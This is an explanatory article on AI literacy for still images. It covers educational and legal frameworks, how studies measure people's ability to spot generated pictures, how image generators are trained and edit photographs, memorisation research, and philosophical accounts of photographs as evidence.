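# AI literacy for images: what users need to understand about how AI-generated and AI-edited pictures are made and what they can show

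## What AI literacy means when the subject is pictures

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill that people without technical training need to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems and judge what they produce. For still pictures, these systems are image generators, which make new images from a written instruction (a prompt), another image, or both. Their output can look exactly like a photograph even though no camera recorded the scene. Generators are also built into phones and editing programs, where people use them to remove a stranger from a holiday picture or sharpen a blurred face. AI literacy for pictures means knowing roughly how such images are made and what they can and cannot show about the world.

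The second part matters because people have long relied on photographs as evidence. Thomson, Pfurtscheller and colleagues (2025), in *We teach young people to write*, write that photographs were once seen as a "mirror" of reality, but that more people now recognise how much choice goes into making one. Generated images further undermine the habit of treating pictures as evidence, because they can be photorealistic and still show an event that never happened.

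### From AI in general to AI that makes things

Much of the present work on AI literacy goes back to *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which defines it as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko reviewed 150 documents, including textbooks, university syllabi and opinion polls, to find out what experts think non-technical learners should understand and what those learners already believe. They identified 17 competencies, none of which requires writing code, and grouped them under five headings: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it.

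Several of the competencies apply to pictures. One is understanding that a computer represents an image as a grid of numbers for the colours of its pixels, and that any such representation leaves something out. Another is being able to describe how the examples a system learned from affect its results. For an image generator, these examples are its training data, the images and captions its makers used to set the model's internal numbers. Long and Magerko also noted that people who know little about a system still form a theory of it, and that this theory, right or wrong, shapes how they use the system. They argued that better knowledge of the workings would help people form more accurate mental models, meaning their ideas of how a system works and what to expect from it. They were reviewing literature and did not test whether people with better mental models judge the output better.

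Their first competency, recognising AI, is the ability to tell which technologies use AI. This part of the list is dated, because someone scrolling through pictures in 2026 usually needs to tell whether a particular picture came from a generator.

*Generative AI Literacy* (Zhang and Magerko, 2025) argues that older AI literacy guidelines were developed around systems that classify things, such as spam filters, or that return the same result for the same input. Generative systems make new content, and their output varies from one attempt to the next. The paper says the older guidelines don't mention that these systems present invented facts as true or that training and running them harms the environment. It also raises the concern that users overestimate the intelligence of a system that responds so well, a tendency known as the Eliza effect, which Long and Magerko had described five years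 earlier.

Zhang and Magerko drew up 12 AI literacy guidelines from a review of 100 sources. They wrote mainly with text systems in mind, and some guidelines, such as repeating earlier context in a long conversation, have little to do with judging pictures. Others apply directly to pictures. Users of image generators often expect the system to interpret a prompt as a human would, and get results they did not want. Bias is also easier to see in a picture than in a paragraph. For example, when someone prompted a generator for Black African doctors treating white children, it produced white doctors and Black children.

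Zhang and Magerko's ninth guideline is the most relevant to pictures. Other writers on generative AI literacy treat the ability to pick out AI-generated content as a key competency, but Zhang and Magerko doubt that people can do this reliably, and expect it to get harder as the systems improve. They would rather have learners know that such content exists and be critical of everything they see. This advice is sensible but limited, because it can also lead people to distrust genuine photographs.

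### What schools, tests and the law now ask for

On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) presented an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. It has four domains and 19 competences, according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. A draft came out in May 2025. More than 2,000 people commented on it, according to Rowe (2026) in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, an announcement on the framework's website. The final version adds expectations at basic, intermediate and advanced levels.

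The framework itself, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), contains three competences that matter for pictures:

- Learners should be able to describe how AI systems perform tasks, in language that clears up common misconceptions. At the basic level this means knowing that AI is a non-human tool whose outputs rest on patterns in data.
- They should be able to decide whether to accept, revise or reject an output, and to check it against trusted sources.
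- They should be able to analyse how AI can safeguard or violate "content authenticity and intellectual property".

The classroom examples for the third competence are about imitation music, poems and art, and about who deserves the credit, although the competence sounds like the place to cover generated photographs. An image generator appears under another competence, in an exercise where pupils make a picture on a theme such as "winter" and explain how their prompt shaped it. The exercise teaches them something about prompts, but it may not teach them anything about the photographs they see in the news.

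The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) will also test Media and AI Literacy in its 2029 round. The 15-year-old pupils will work in simulated online environments, including social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. The round as a whole covers more than 90 countries and economies, according to Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029*.

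The first draft of the *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving a quarter of the test time to analysing and evaluating content, which includes judging the credibility of media made by people and by AI. One of its sample questions for learners is whether AI was involved in a message and, if so, whether it generated, edited or curated the message. That is a better question than "real or fake?", because it covers photographs that a generator has partly altered. The draft is weaker on how generative AI works. It describes generative AI in general as predicting what is most likely to come next, which is a fair description of a text generator, but many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps.

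Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act originally obliged the organisations that supply AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers) to ensure their staff's AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened the duty, on the grounds that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Under the new wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, they need not reach any specific level of literacy. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

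Both versions of Article 4 concern the people who work with AI. Under this article, a newspaper that uses an image generator has a duty to its picture desk but not to its readers. Separate labelling rules are meant to help readers.

### Three kinds of picture

Suppose a woman photographs a shopping street with her phone on a wet morning. The picture shows four pedestrians, a parked van and, further off, a shop with a sign too small to read. It is a camera photograph, so light from the street reached the sensor and the pattern of pixels depends on what was there. If there had been five pedestrians in view, the picture would have been different.

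A woman photographs a street and uses her phone to remove a van from the picture. A generator fills the gap with a stretch of kerb and the lower half of a shopfront. The result is an AI-edited photograph, meaning a camera photograph in which a generator has replaced or added some or all of the pixels. The pedestrians still come from the camera, but the van blocked its view of that part of the shopfront, so the generator supplied a plausible version.

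She might also enlarge the distant sign and let the software sharpen it. This edit, called AI enhancement, adds detail to a blurred, dark or small photograph by generating plausible pixels, so any crisp letters that appear on the sign may not match the real ones.

A man who has never visited the street types a prompt asking for a shopping street in the rain with four pedestrians and a parked van. He gets an AI-generated image, which means that a generator made all of it and no camera recorded the scene. It may look much like the woman's photograph, but the street and the morning it shows need not have existed.

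These kinds overlap. A phone camera processes every photograph before its owner sees it. The software works out full colour from a sensor that records only part of it at each point, reduces noise, sharpens edges and often merges several exposures taken in quick succession. Some phones use trained networks for part of this work. So the woman's first picture already involved a good deal of computation, and there is no sharp line between routine noise reduction and enhancement that makes up detail.

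The boundary between edited and generated pictures is also unclear. If someone has a generator redraw her street photograph as it might look at dusk, the generator may replace every pixel, but the pedestrians' positions still come from the photograph. For a viewer, knowing which parts of the picture depend on the real street and which the generator supplied often matters more than knowing whether the picture is called edited or generated.

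### How studies measure judgement

Most experiments on AI literacy for images simplify it by showing people a mix of real photographs and AI-generated images and asking them to say which are which. Each viewer gets two accuracy scores, one for the share of real images they correctly call real and one for the share of generated images they correctly call generated. The average of the two is a simple measure of discernment, the ability to tell generated images from real ones, that counts both kinds of mistake.

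Both scores are necessary because a viewer can raise either one without learning anything. Someone who calls every picture fake scores 100% on the fakes and 0% on the real images, for an average of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Response bias is the tendency to favour one answer whatever the picture shows.

Real viewers are less extreme, which makes the problem harder to spot. A hypothetical course teaches people to look for artefacts, which are visible errors typical of generated images, such as a shadow that does not match its light source. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

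| Viewer | Correct on generated images | Correct on real images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything fake | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Calls everything real | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Before the course | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| After the course, more suspicious | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| After the course, more discerning | 80% | 70% | 75% |

The last two viewers both gained 20 points on generated images, so a study that tested people only on fakes would report the same success for each. But the first viewer has just become more inclined to say "fake" and now rejects half of all genuine photographs.

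Some researchers use a pair of measures from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that separates ability from bias. Let H be the share of generated images that a viewer calls generated, and F the share of real images that the viewer wrongly calls generated. The function z turns each share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Then:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is zero for a viewer who cannot tell the two apart;
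- criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], which is negative for a viewer who leans towards "generated" and positive for one who leans towards "real".

Before the course, H is 0.60 and F is 0.30, so d′ is about 0.78 and c is about 0.14. For the more suspicious viewer, H is 0.80 and F is 0.50, so d′ is about 0.84 and c is about −0.42. The ability to tell the images apart has barely changed, but the lean toward one answer has reversed.

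The share of generated pictures also matters. Tests often contain equal numbers of real and generated images, but the pictures people see in daily life may not be evenly split. If 10 pictures in 100 are generated, the more suspicious viewer catches 8 of them but also rejects 45 of the 90 real photographs, so 45 of the 53 pictures this person calls fake are real. Advice to be critical of everything can therefore lead people to reject many real photographs, at least when they take it as advice to disbelieve.

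Even a good discernment score leaves much unmeasured. The woman's photograph with the van removed fits neither answer in a two-way test. A viewer who correctly says that AI has sharpened the shop sign may still believe the name on it. Knowing how the picture was made might help that viewer, but skill at spotting artefacts would not.

Researchers disagree about whether knowing how generative AI works helps people use it or judge its output. Zhang and Magerko left this technical information out of their 12 guidelines because they think it is unlikely to improve how people use generative AI in practice. Thomson and colleagues argue that it helps people understand the output better and assess it more critically. These claims can both be true, since a person can write good prompts without being good at reading pictures. But they support different choices about what to teach, and neither is backed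 by an experiment.

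## How an image generator is built and how it makes a picture

Before releasing an image generator, a developer trains it by running a huge collection of captioned pictures through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers. During generation, which starts when someone enters a prompt and usually takes seconds, the system uses those numbers to compute a new image without changing them. The model has no access to the training pictures at this stage, so a prompt for a shopping street in the rain does not retrieve stored photographs of streets.

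### Collecting pictures and describing them

Most developers describe the sources of their training pictures only in broad terms. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI trained its September 2026 image models on public material from the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists similar sources, including crawled web pages, licensed data, user data and AI-generated data.

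Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, gave more detail about its training data in a form the European Union requires, the *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Its FLUX 3 model, from July 2026, learned from more than 1 billion images, as well as video and sound. The form asks only for a range, and this is the highest one. The company did not run its own web crawlers. It used open datasets, bought others under confidential agreements, commissioned some pictures from vendors and drew on customers' use of its models unless they opted out. It also trained FLUX 3 on pictures generated by its earlier models, so some of what FLUX 3 learned about how the world looks did not come from photographs.

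Exact counts are rare. Getty Images, the picture agency, reports one for its own generator: 479 million licensed images.

Developers then filter the collection to remove duplicates and pictures that are illegal, harmful or of poor quality. A model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears many times in its training data, so removing duplicates also reduces this risk.

The captions need work too, because the text that comes with a picture on the web is often a file name, an advertising slogan or a few words for blind readers. A network can't learn to put four pedestrians in a street from a caption that reads "Summer sale". Many developers therefore have another AI system write longer captions, which is called recaptioning. Betker and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, trained OpenAI's DALL·E 3 on a mix in which 95% of the captions came from such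 a system. Getty Images lists up to 120 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text for "image data enrichment", or no more than about 250 per picture.

Captions also reflect their writers' assumptions. Cybernetic Forests' *Diagram of an AI Image System* notes that people tend to caption a picture of a man and a woman marrying as "a wedding" and a picture of two men marrying as "a gay wedding". A network trained on these captions will link the word "wedding" to a man and a woman, which is one source of stereotyped output.

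### Training a network to predict noise

The step-by-step removal of random noise, the method behind most image generators of the past few years, is called diffusion. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out the version that later systems built on in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Its training exercise is simple. The software takes a training picture, adds a known amount of random noise, and has the network predict the noise. For each pixel the noisy value is

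xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · e

Here x₀ is the pixel's original value, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and e is a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The number a sets how much of the picture remains at noise level t. When a is close to 1, the picture is almost clean, and when a is close to 0, it is almost entirely noise.

For example, a light pixel might have x₀ = 0.8, with a random draw of e = −0.5 and a = 0.25. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5 and the square root of 0.75 is about 0.866, so the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.5), or about −0.033, which is mid-grey.

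The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and produces a prediction of the noise, ê. If ê is exactly −0.5, rearranging the formula recovers the original pixel:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − a) · ê) / √a = (−0.033 + 0.433) / 0.5 = 0.8

If ê is −0.3 instead, the same calculation gives about 0.45, which is too dark. Because the software added the noise, it can measure the error as the squared difference between the true noise e and the estimate ê, here 0.04. It then changes the network's numbers very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training repeats these steps an enormous number of times, each time with another picture, noise level and random draw of noise.

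The network cannot tell from a single pixel how much of its value is noise. A value of −0.033 might be a light pixel with dark noise on it or a grey pixel with hardly any noise. To do better than guess, the network has to use the rest of the picture and the caption. If the neighbouring pixels look like a pale wall, this pixel is probably part of the wall too. Over many pictures, the network's numbers come to reflect regularities of this kind, such as kerbs continuing behind parked cars and wet pavements reflecting shop lights. Training does not check whether a scene took place, so staged photographs, film stills and news pictures all count as equally good examples.

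### Tuning on what people prefer

After this training, a network can make pictures, but many are dull or ignore part of the prompt. Developers usually tune it further on human preferences. Often, people see two pictures generated from the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices and scores new pictures, and the developer adjusts the generator so that its pictures score higher. This tuning is still part of training because it changes the model's numbers before release.

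Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports human-preference data, and its card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) mentions "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" for the image model marketed as Nano Banana 2. Neither card gives the raters' instructions. Whatever the instructions were, a rater comparing two generated pictures of a rainy street can judge which is more attractive and which fits the prompt, but has no real street to compare them with. This kind of tuning therefore makes pictures more convincing, but no better as records of real scenes.

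### Turning noise into a picture

To generate a picture, the software fills a grid with random numbers. The network, given the prompt in place of a caption, predicts the noise in the grid as it did in training, and the formula for x̂₀ then gives a first estimate of a clean image. The worked example began with a true value of 0.8 before noise was added, but here there is no original picture to recover. The estimate is only a picture that would be plausible given these random numbers and this prompt.

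The first estimate is poor, partly because the formula divides by √a. When a is 0.01, a mistake in the predicted noise becomes about ten times larger in the estimated pixel. More fundamentally, the same static could have come from countless pictures, and a network trained to keep its squared error small will predict something like their average, which is a blur.

So the software removes only part of the noise at a time. It mixes the estimate with the predicted noise again, at a slightly lower noise level a′:

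x_next = √a′ · x̂₀ + √(1 − a′) · ê

With x̂₀ = 0.8, ê = −0.5 and a′ = 0.5, the pixel moves from −0.033 to about 0.21. The network then makes another prediction from this cleaner picture, and the cycle repeats, often a few dozen times. Broad shapes settle early, and fine texture comes last. Some developers train a model further so that it needs only a few steps. Different starting noise leads to a different street, which is why the same prompt can give a new picture each time.

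Left alone, this process follows the prompt rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual remedy. During training the software sometimes withholds the caption, so that the network learns to predict noise without one. At generation time it makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

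ê = ê(without) + w · [ê(with) − ê(without)]

Suppose that for our pixel the network predicts −0.4 without the prompt and −0.5 with it. A guidance strength of w = 1 gives a prediction of −0.5 and an estimated pixel value of 0.8. With w = 2 the prediction becomes −0.6 and the pixel value about 0.97, which is nearly white. With w = 5 the pixel value is about 1.49, which is outside the scale. Strong guidance can produce the glaring colours and hard contrast that people came to associate with AI images. It also makes the results less varied, because it pushes every picture towards the features that most distinguish the prompt.

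Most systems add and remove noise in a compressed version of the picture rather than in its pixels, which saves a great deal of computing. A separate network, the encoder, first compresses each training picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder turns such a grid back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, represents a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. The compression loses some fine detail, which the decoder replaces with plausible detail, and this matters when people edit photographs.

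### Flow matching and image tokens

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion with simpler arithmetic. In its most common form, the training software mixes picture and noise along a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · e

At t = 0, xₜ is all picture, and at t = 1 it is all noise. The network learns to predict the direction from picture to noise, e − x₀. For the same pixel, halfway along the line, xₜ is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.15, and the direction is −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3. Going back half the distance gives 0.15 + 0.65 = 0.8, the original value. To generate a picture, the software starts from noise and takes a series of steps against the predicted direction. It still needs several steps because many lines from many training pictures cross at any one point, and the network predicts their average direction. For the viewer nothing changes, because the software still makes the picture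 from random numbers under the influence of a prompt.

Other generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. An encoder divides each training picture into small areas and replaces each one with an image token, a visual building block from a fixed list. The first DALL·E, which OpenAI presented in 2021, turned a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 1,024 tokens from a list of 8,192. During training, the network learns to predict each token from the caption and the tokens before it. To make a new picture, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. This repeats until the grid is full, and a decoder then turns the tokens into pixels.

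In a basic token-based system, early tokens constrain later ones and the software does not go back to change them, whereas diffusion revises the whole picture at every step. Developers also combine the methods, for example by having a token-based network lay out the picture and a diffusion network render it.

An AI literacy lesson that says "AI images start as noise" describes diffusion and flow matching well, but it is wrong for a purely token-based generator. In all of these systems, training sets the model's numbers from examples. To generate an image, the model computes pixels from those numbers, the user's input and some randomness.

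### What the product adds around the model

People usually use an image generator through a product such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, where other software stands between them and the generator. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, describes how a language model can call the image generator as a tool during a conversation. The text that reaches the generator can then differ from what the person typed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can "turn a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". If a man asks only for a street in the rain and gets one with a tram and a flower stall, the additions may come from a rewritten prompt or from the generator itself, and he usually has no way to tell which. Cybernetic Forests points to research suggesting that OpenAI's earlier DALL·E 2 also quietly added words to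 prompts, to make the people in its pictures more diverse.

The product also blocks requests. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI checks the request before generation, then any picture the user supplies, and then the finished image. The company tested the slower, more precise of its two new models on prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. The system made a harmless image in 77.0% of cases, blocked the result in 21.9%, and let a forbidden image through in 1.09%. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts were deliberately difficult, but they do show that a refusal often comes from the surrounding software, which blocks a picture the model could have made.

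A model's training data stops at some date. For Nano Banana 2, that date was January 2025, more than a year before its release, so the data could not include photos of a building finished after that. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the system can now use live text and image search results while it makes a picture. Naina Raisinghani, a product manager at Google DeepMind, wrote that this helps the model "more accurately render specific subjects" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

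Google DeepMind's own tests suggest that search and reasoning improve an image's factual accuracy more than its appearance. The company compared Nano Banana 2 with and without these features, using a rating scale like the one for chess players. The version with them scored 1079 for overall preference and the version without them scored 1073, with overlapping margins of error. The difference was clear for the factual accuracy of infographics, where the scores were 1114 and 1074. The company turned on reasoning and both kinds of search together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

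An image model does not search its training pictures when it generates a new one. But the product built around the model may run a web search at that point and give the model the pictures it finds as extra input, like a photograph that the user uploads. This does not change the model's numbers, and the model still computes new pixels for the output.

### What the leading models disclose

People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image tools, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026). How those tools work is largely secret. In March 2025, OpenAI said that the image generator in its GPT-4o model was autoregressive, meaning that it produced a picture piece by piece in sequence, unlike DALL·E, which used diffusion. The system card for Images 2.5 doesn't give the method, the model size or the number of training images. OpenAI has since released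 a newer model and published a guide to using it, the *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*.

For the design and training data of Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which in turn refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. That card describes a model that takes in pictures but produces only text. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, and it uses only part of its network for each token. Google DeepMind doesn't explain in any of these documents how Nano Banana 2 makes an image. The company measures Nano Banana 2's output in tokens, but that alone doesn't show whether the model generates them in sequence.

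*FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a summary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes FLUX 3 as a flow matching model built on a transformer but doesn't give the model's size. So it would be a mistake to say that all leading generators use diffusion, or that they have all moved to tokens. Public sources don't establish which method the two most widely known product families use.

The public now knows a little more about training data because European law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of it. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades these summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness.

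| Image model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBO | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| GPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image | Meta | C | D+ |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D |
| Midjourney models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

The AI Accountability Lab could find no public summary of training data for 46 models that it believes need one, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and several versions of FLUX.2. The existing summaries have large gaps. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the official form asks for them. A photographer who wants to know whether a model was trained on her pictures will seldom find out from these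 summaries.

Developers are more forthcoming about what their models can do, and some old advice for spotting generated images is now out of date. Garbled lettering was once a reliable sign. OpenAI reported much better dense text in April 2026, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* described progress in other scripts. The other famous fault was hands with too many fingers. Google DeepMind's February 2026 list of known weaknesses in Nano Banana 2 did not mention hands, but it did include blurry small text, long paragraphs, confusion between left and right, and people who look slightly different after an edit. Google has upgraded the model since then, and *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports cleaner text in the November version of the company's picture editor. Mistakes still occur, but a picture with normal hands and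 legible text may well be generated.

### Why a model is not a database of pictures

An image model cannot simply be a store of its training pictures, because its file is far too small. The file for Stable Diffusion version 1.4 is about 4.3 gigabytes, and its developers drew on a collection of about 2.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. That is about 1.9 bytes per picture, or roughly the space taken by two letters of plain English text. An uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 bytes.

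The result is rough because training did not cover the entire collection. Much of it used about 600 million pictures selected for scoring well on looks, and dividing by that number gives about 7 bytes per picture. Newer models are bigger, but one with 30 billion two-byte numbers, trained on 1 billion pictures, would still have 60 bytes per picture, enough for a short sentence about it. No compression method could fit every training picture into so little space. The model's numbers mostly hold what many pictures have in common.

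In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024) showed directly that an image generator can do more than retrieve stored pictures. They trained two networks on sets of face photographs with no picture in common, then started both from the same random noise. When the sets were very small, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 100,000 photographs in each set, the two networks produced almost the same face, which was in neither set. Two databases with different contents could not have done that. The networks were small and the faces were low-resolution, but the experiment is clearer evidence than a comparison of file sizes.

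### When a model does reproduce a training picture

Two bytes per picture is an average, so a model can store far more about a few pictures. Memorisation means that a model can reproduce a particular training picture almost exactly.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion reproduces pictures from its training data. They picked the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in that data and generated 500 images from the caption of each, 175 million in all. Images generated from the same caption normally differ, so where many came out nearly identical, the researchers compared them with the training picture. They found 109 near-copies, including a portrait of a named woman. That is about 3 in 10,000 of the pictures they had chosen as the most likely to be copied, so the rate for an ordinary picture should be much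 lower.

The researchers also extracted pictures that had occurred only once in the training data, so repetition was not the only cause. They tried 500 unusual pictures from the training data of Google's Imagen and extracted three. The same approach extracted none from Stable Diffusion. They also extracted 1,280 pictures from small models trained on a research set of 50,000 tiny images.

Token-based generators also memorise some of their training pictures. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) extracted 698 training pictures from one large model of this type. The model was trained on a research collection of just over a million images, which is tiny by commercial standards, so the figure does not apply to commercial products.

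A diffusion network that achieved the lowest possible error on a finite set of training pictures would reproduce only those pictures, so it is somewhat surprising that models don't memorise more. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. In their experiments, the amount of training a network needed to make good pictures stayed about the same as the training set grew, while the amount before it began to copy rose in proportion to the size of the set. With a large collection, a developer can therefore stop training long before copying begins. A picture that appears hundreds of times in the collection loses this protection, which is one reason to remove duplicates.

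These results come from open or research models, because outsiders need the training data to recognise a copy. OpenAI reports no test of memorisation in its card for Images 2.5, and Google DeepMind reports none for Nano Banana 2, so for the products that most people use, it is unknown how often they reproduce training pictures. It would be more accurate to teach beginners that a model keeps almost none of its training pictures but can reproduce some of them, especially famous or much-copied ones, than to teach that it contains no pictures.

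### How AI editing works

A generator can change a photograph in two ways, and a request such as "remove the van" may trigger either. One is to fill in a marked region, called a mask. The user paints over the van, or software finds its outline. In one simple method, the generator runs its usual steps from noise to picture, and after each step the software replaces everything outside the mask with the original photograph, with noise added to the matching level. The network therefore works from the real surroundings throughout, and it produces kerb and shopfront that join up with them. At the end, the software can paste the original pixels back outside the mask, so that everything there still comes from the camera.

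If the generator works on a compressed version of the picture, even the parts nobody edited pass through the encoder and decoder, which may change small details such as distant lettering. Pasting the original back over those parts undoes these changes.

The other way is to regenerate the whole picture. The model takes the photograph and the prompt as inputs and computes a new image that resembles the photograph except for the missing van. In an older variant, the software adds noise to the photograph and the generator then removes the noise. At a = 0.25, for example, each pixel starts with half its original value plus noise, so the layout tends to survive but the details can change.

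Both variants generate every pixel anew. The pedestrians look the same because training has made the model good at reproducing parts of its input, but nothing in the process guarantees that they will. If the encoder dropped the pattern on a scarf, the model has to make one up. The model also tends to produce what its training on other pictures and people's preferences made likely, which can straighten a crooked sign or smooth a face. The woman who asked only for the van to be removed might not notice that a shop name has also changed slightly.

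OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that "repeated edits can still change details you intended to preserve", and advises anyone who needs a region to stay identical to paste the approved edit into the original image. OpenAI gives the same advice for GPT-Image-2.6. The risk builds up over repeated edits. If a small detail had a 95% chance of surviving each edit (an invented figure), it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

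A mask doesn't always keep the rest of the image from changing. In a 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Recommend Updating GPT-Image-1 Masking Documentation*, a user complained that the company's instructions promised to leave the area outside the mask untouched, but that the model regenerated the entire image. The user said OpenAI's support staff had called this a known limitation. Some products don't let users draw a mask. Artlist, which offers OpenAI's models to video makers, tells customers that they must steer edits with the prompt alone.

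OpenAI describes Images 2.5, one of the newest editors, as better at changing only what the user asked for. Gangwar writes that Google makes a similar promise for Nano Banana 2.1, and that unrequested changes are a common fault of AI editors. 杨 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *谷歌 AI 图像模型 Nano Banana 2.1 发布*, that users of this model can select and alter part of a picture without regenerating all of it. These are the companies' own descriptions, and none includes a figure for how many pixels outside the edit stay the same.

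Someone who has both the original and the edited picture can overlay them to see where they differ. A viewer who has only the edited picture cannot tell from the words "edited with AI" whether the generator replaced one van or redrew the whole street.

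## What photographs, edited photographs and generated images can show

To learn about a scene from a picture, a viewer needs to know which features of the picture would have been different if the scene had been different. The woman's first street photograph would have changed if the street had looked different, but no pedestrian on any street that morning could have changed the picture the man generated. Philosophers developed this test for photographs, and it separates photographs, edited photographs and generated images better than any judgement of how realistic they look.

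### Why a photograph counts as evidence

Walton (1984) argued in *Transparent Pictures* that photographs are transparent, so that someone who looks at an old family photograph literally sees their dead relatives, much as an astronomer sees a distant star through a telescope. His main reason is that photographs pass the test above. If your great-grandmother had smiled instead of frowning, her photograph would have looked different, whatever the photographer believed about her mood. A painted portrait can also change with the sitter's expression, but only if the painter notices it and decides to paint it. A camera records things that nobody noticed, and Walton gives the examples of stray chickens, warts and dirty dishes.

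Few philosophers accept that people literally see through photographs. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, point out that ordinary sight, even with a mirror or telescope, depends on where the object is in relation to the viewer. If a vase moves, its reflection moves too, but a photograph of the vase stays the same even if someone carries it around the world.

They keep the part of Walton's idea that concerns evidence and restate it in terms of information, using a thermometer as their example. When the thermometer reads 72°F, the room is much more likely to be at 72°F than when it shows another number, and if the room were warmer, the reading would change. A second, unconnected room might also be at 72°F, but only by coincidence, so the reading carries no information about that room. A sign s carries information about a fact f only if P(f | s) is greater than P(f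 | not s) and the difference comes from a real connection between s and f.

The second room is a good model for a generated image that turns out to be accurate. A street somewhere may have looked just like the man's picture, with rain, four pedestrians and a parked van, but the picture would still carry no information about that street.

Cohen and Meskin argue that photographs are useful because they carry information about how things looked even when the viewer is nowhere near them. An accurate painted portrait can do this too, yet people trust it less. They suggest this is because viewers can recognise a photograph and believe that photographs generally carry this information, but they recognise an accurate portrait only as a portrait and know that portraits may be inaccurate. Bird-watchers do trust drawings of birds, because they know what such drawings are for. So trust in photographs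 depends partly on habit and history. This helps explain why photorealistic generated images can be so persuasive, because viewers take them for photographs and trust them as they have learned to trust photographs.

### Staging, framing and retouching

A photograph can pass the test and still mislead. The woman could have asked four friends to walk down the street, waited an hour for a crowd to clear, or pointed her phone away from some roadworks. In each case the pixels depend on what stood in front of the lens, so the picture is good evidence of what was there but poor evidence that the street is usually quiet. The pixels also seldom show when or where the picture was taken, and viewers often take both from a caption.

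Critics had long argued against the realism of photographs by pointing to the photographer's control and personal attitudes. Walton answered that the strength of these arguments depends on what the claim of realism means. If it means only that the picture depends on what was in front of the camera, the claim holds even when the photographer stages the scene or chooses the framing.

Retouching is a more serious objection because, as the philosopher Catharine Abell notes, painting over a photograph can break its dependence on the scene. Photographers have been able to retouch negatives and prints, and to combine several negatives in one print, since the nineteenth century, as Hyska recounts in *The politics of past and future*. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) discusses a series of altered Soviet images. The last shows Stalin alone and is, in her view, more painting than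 photograph.

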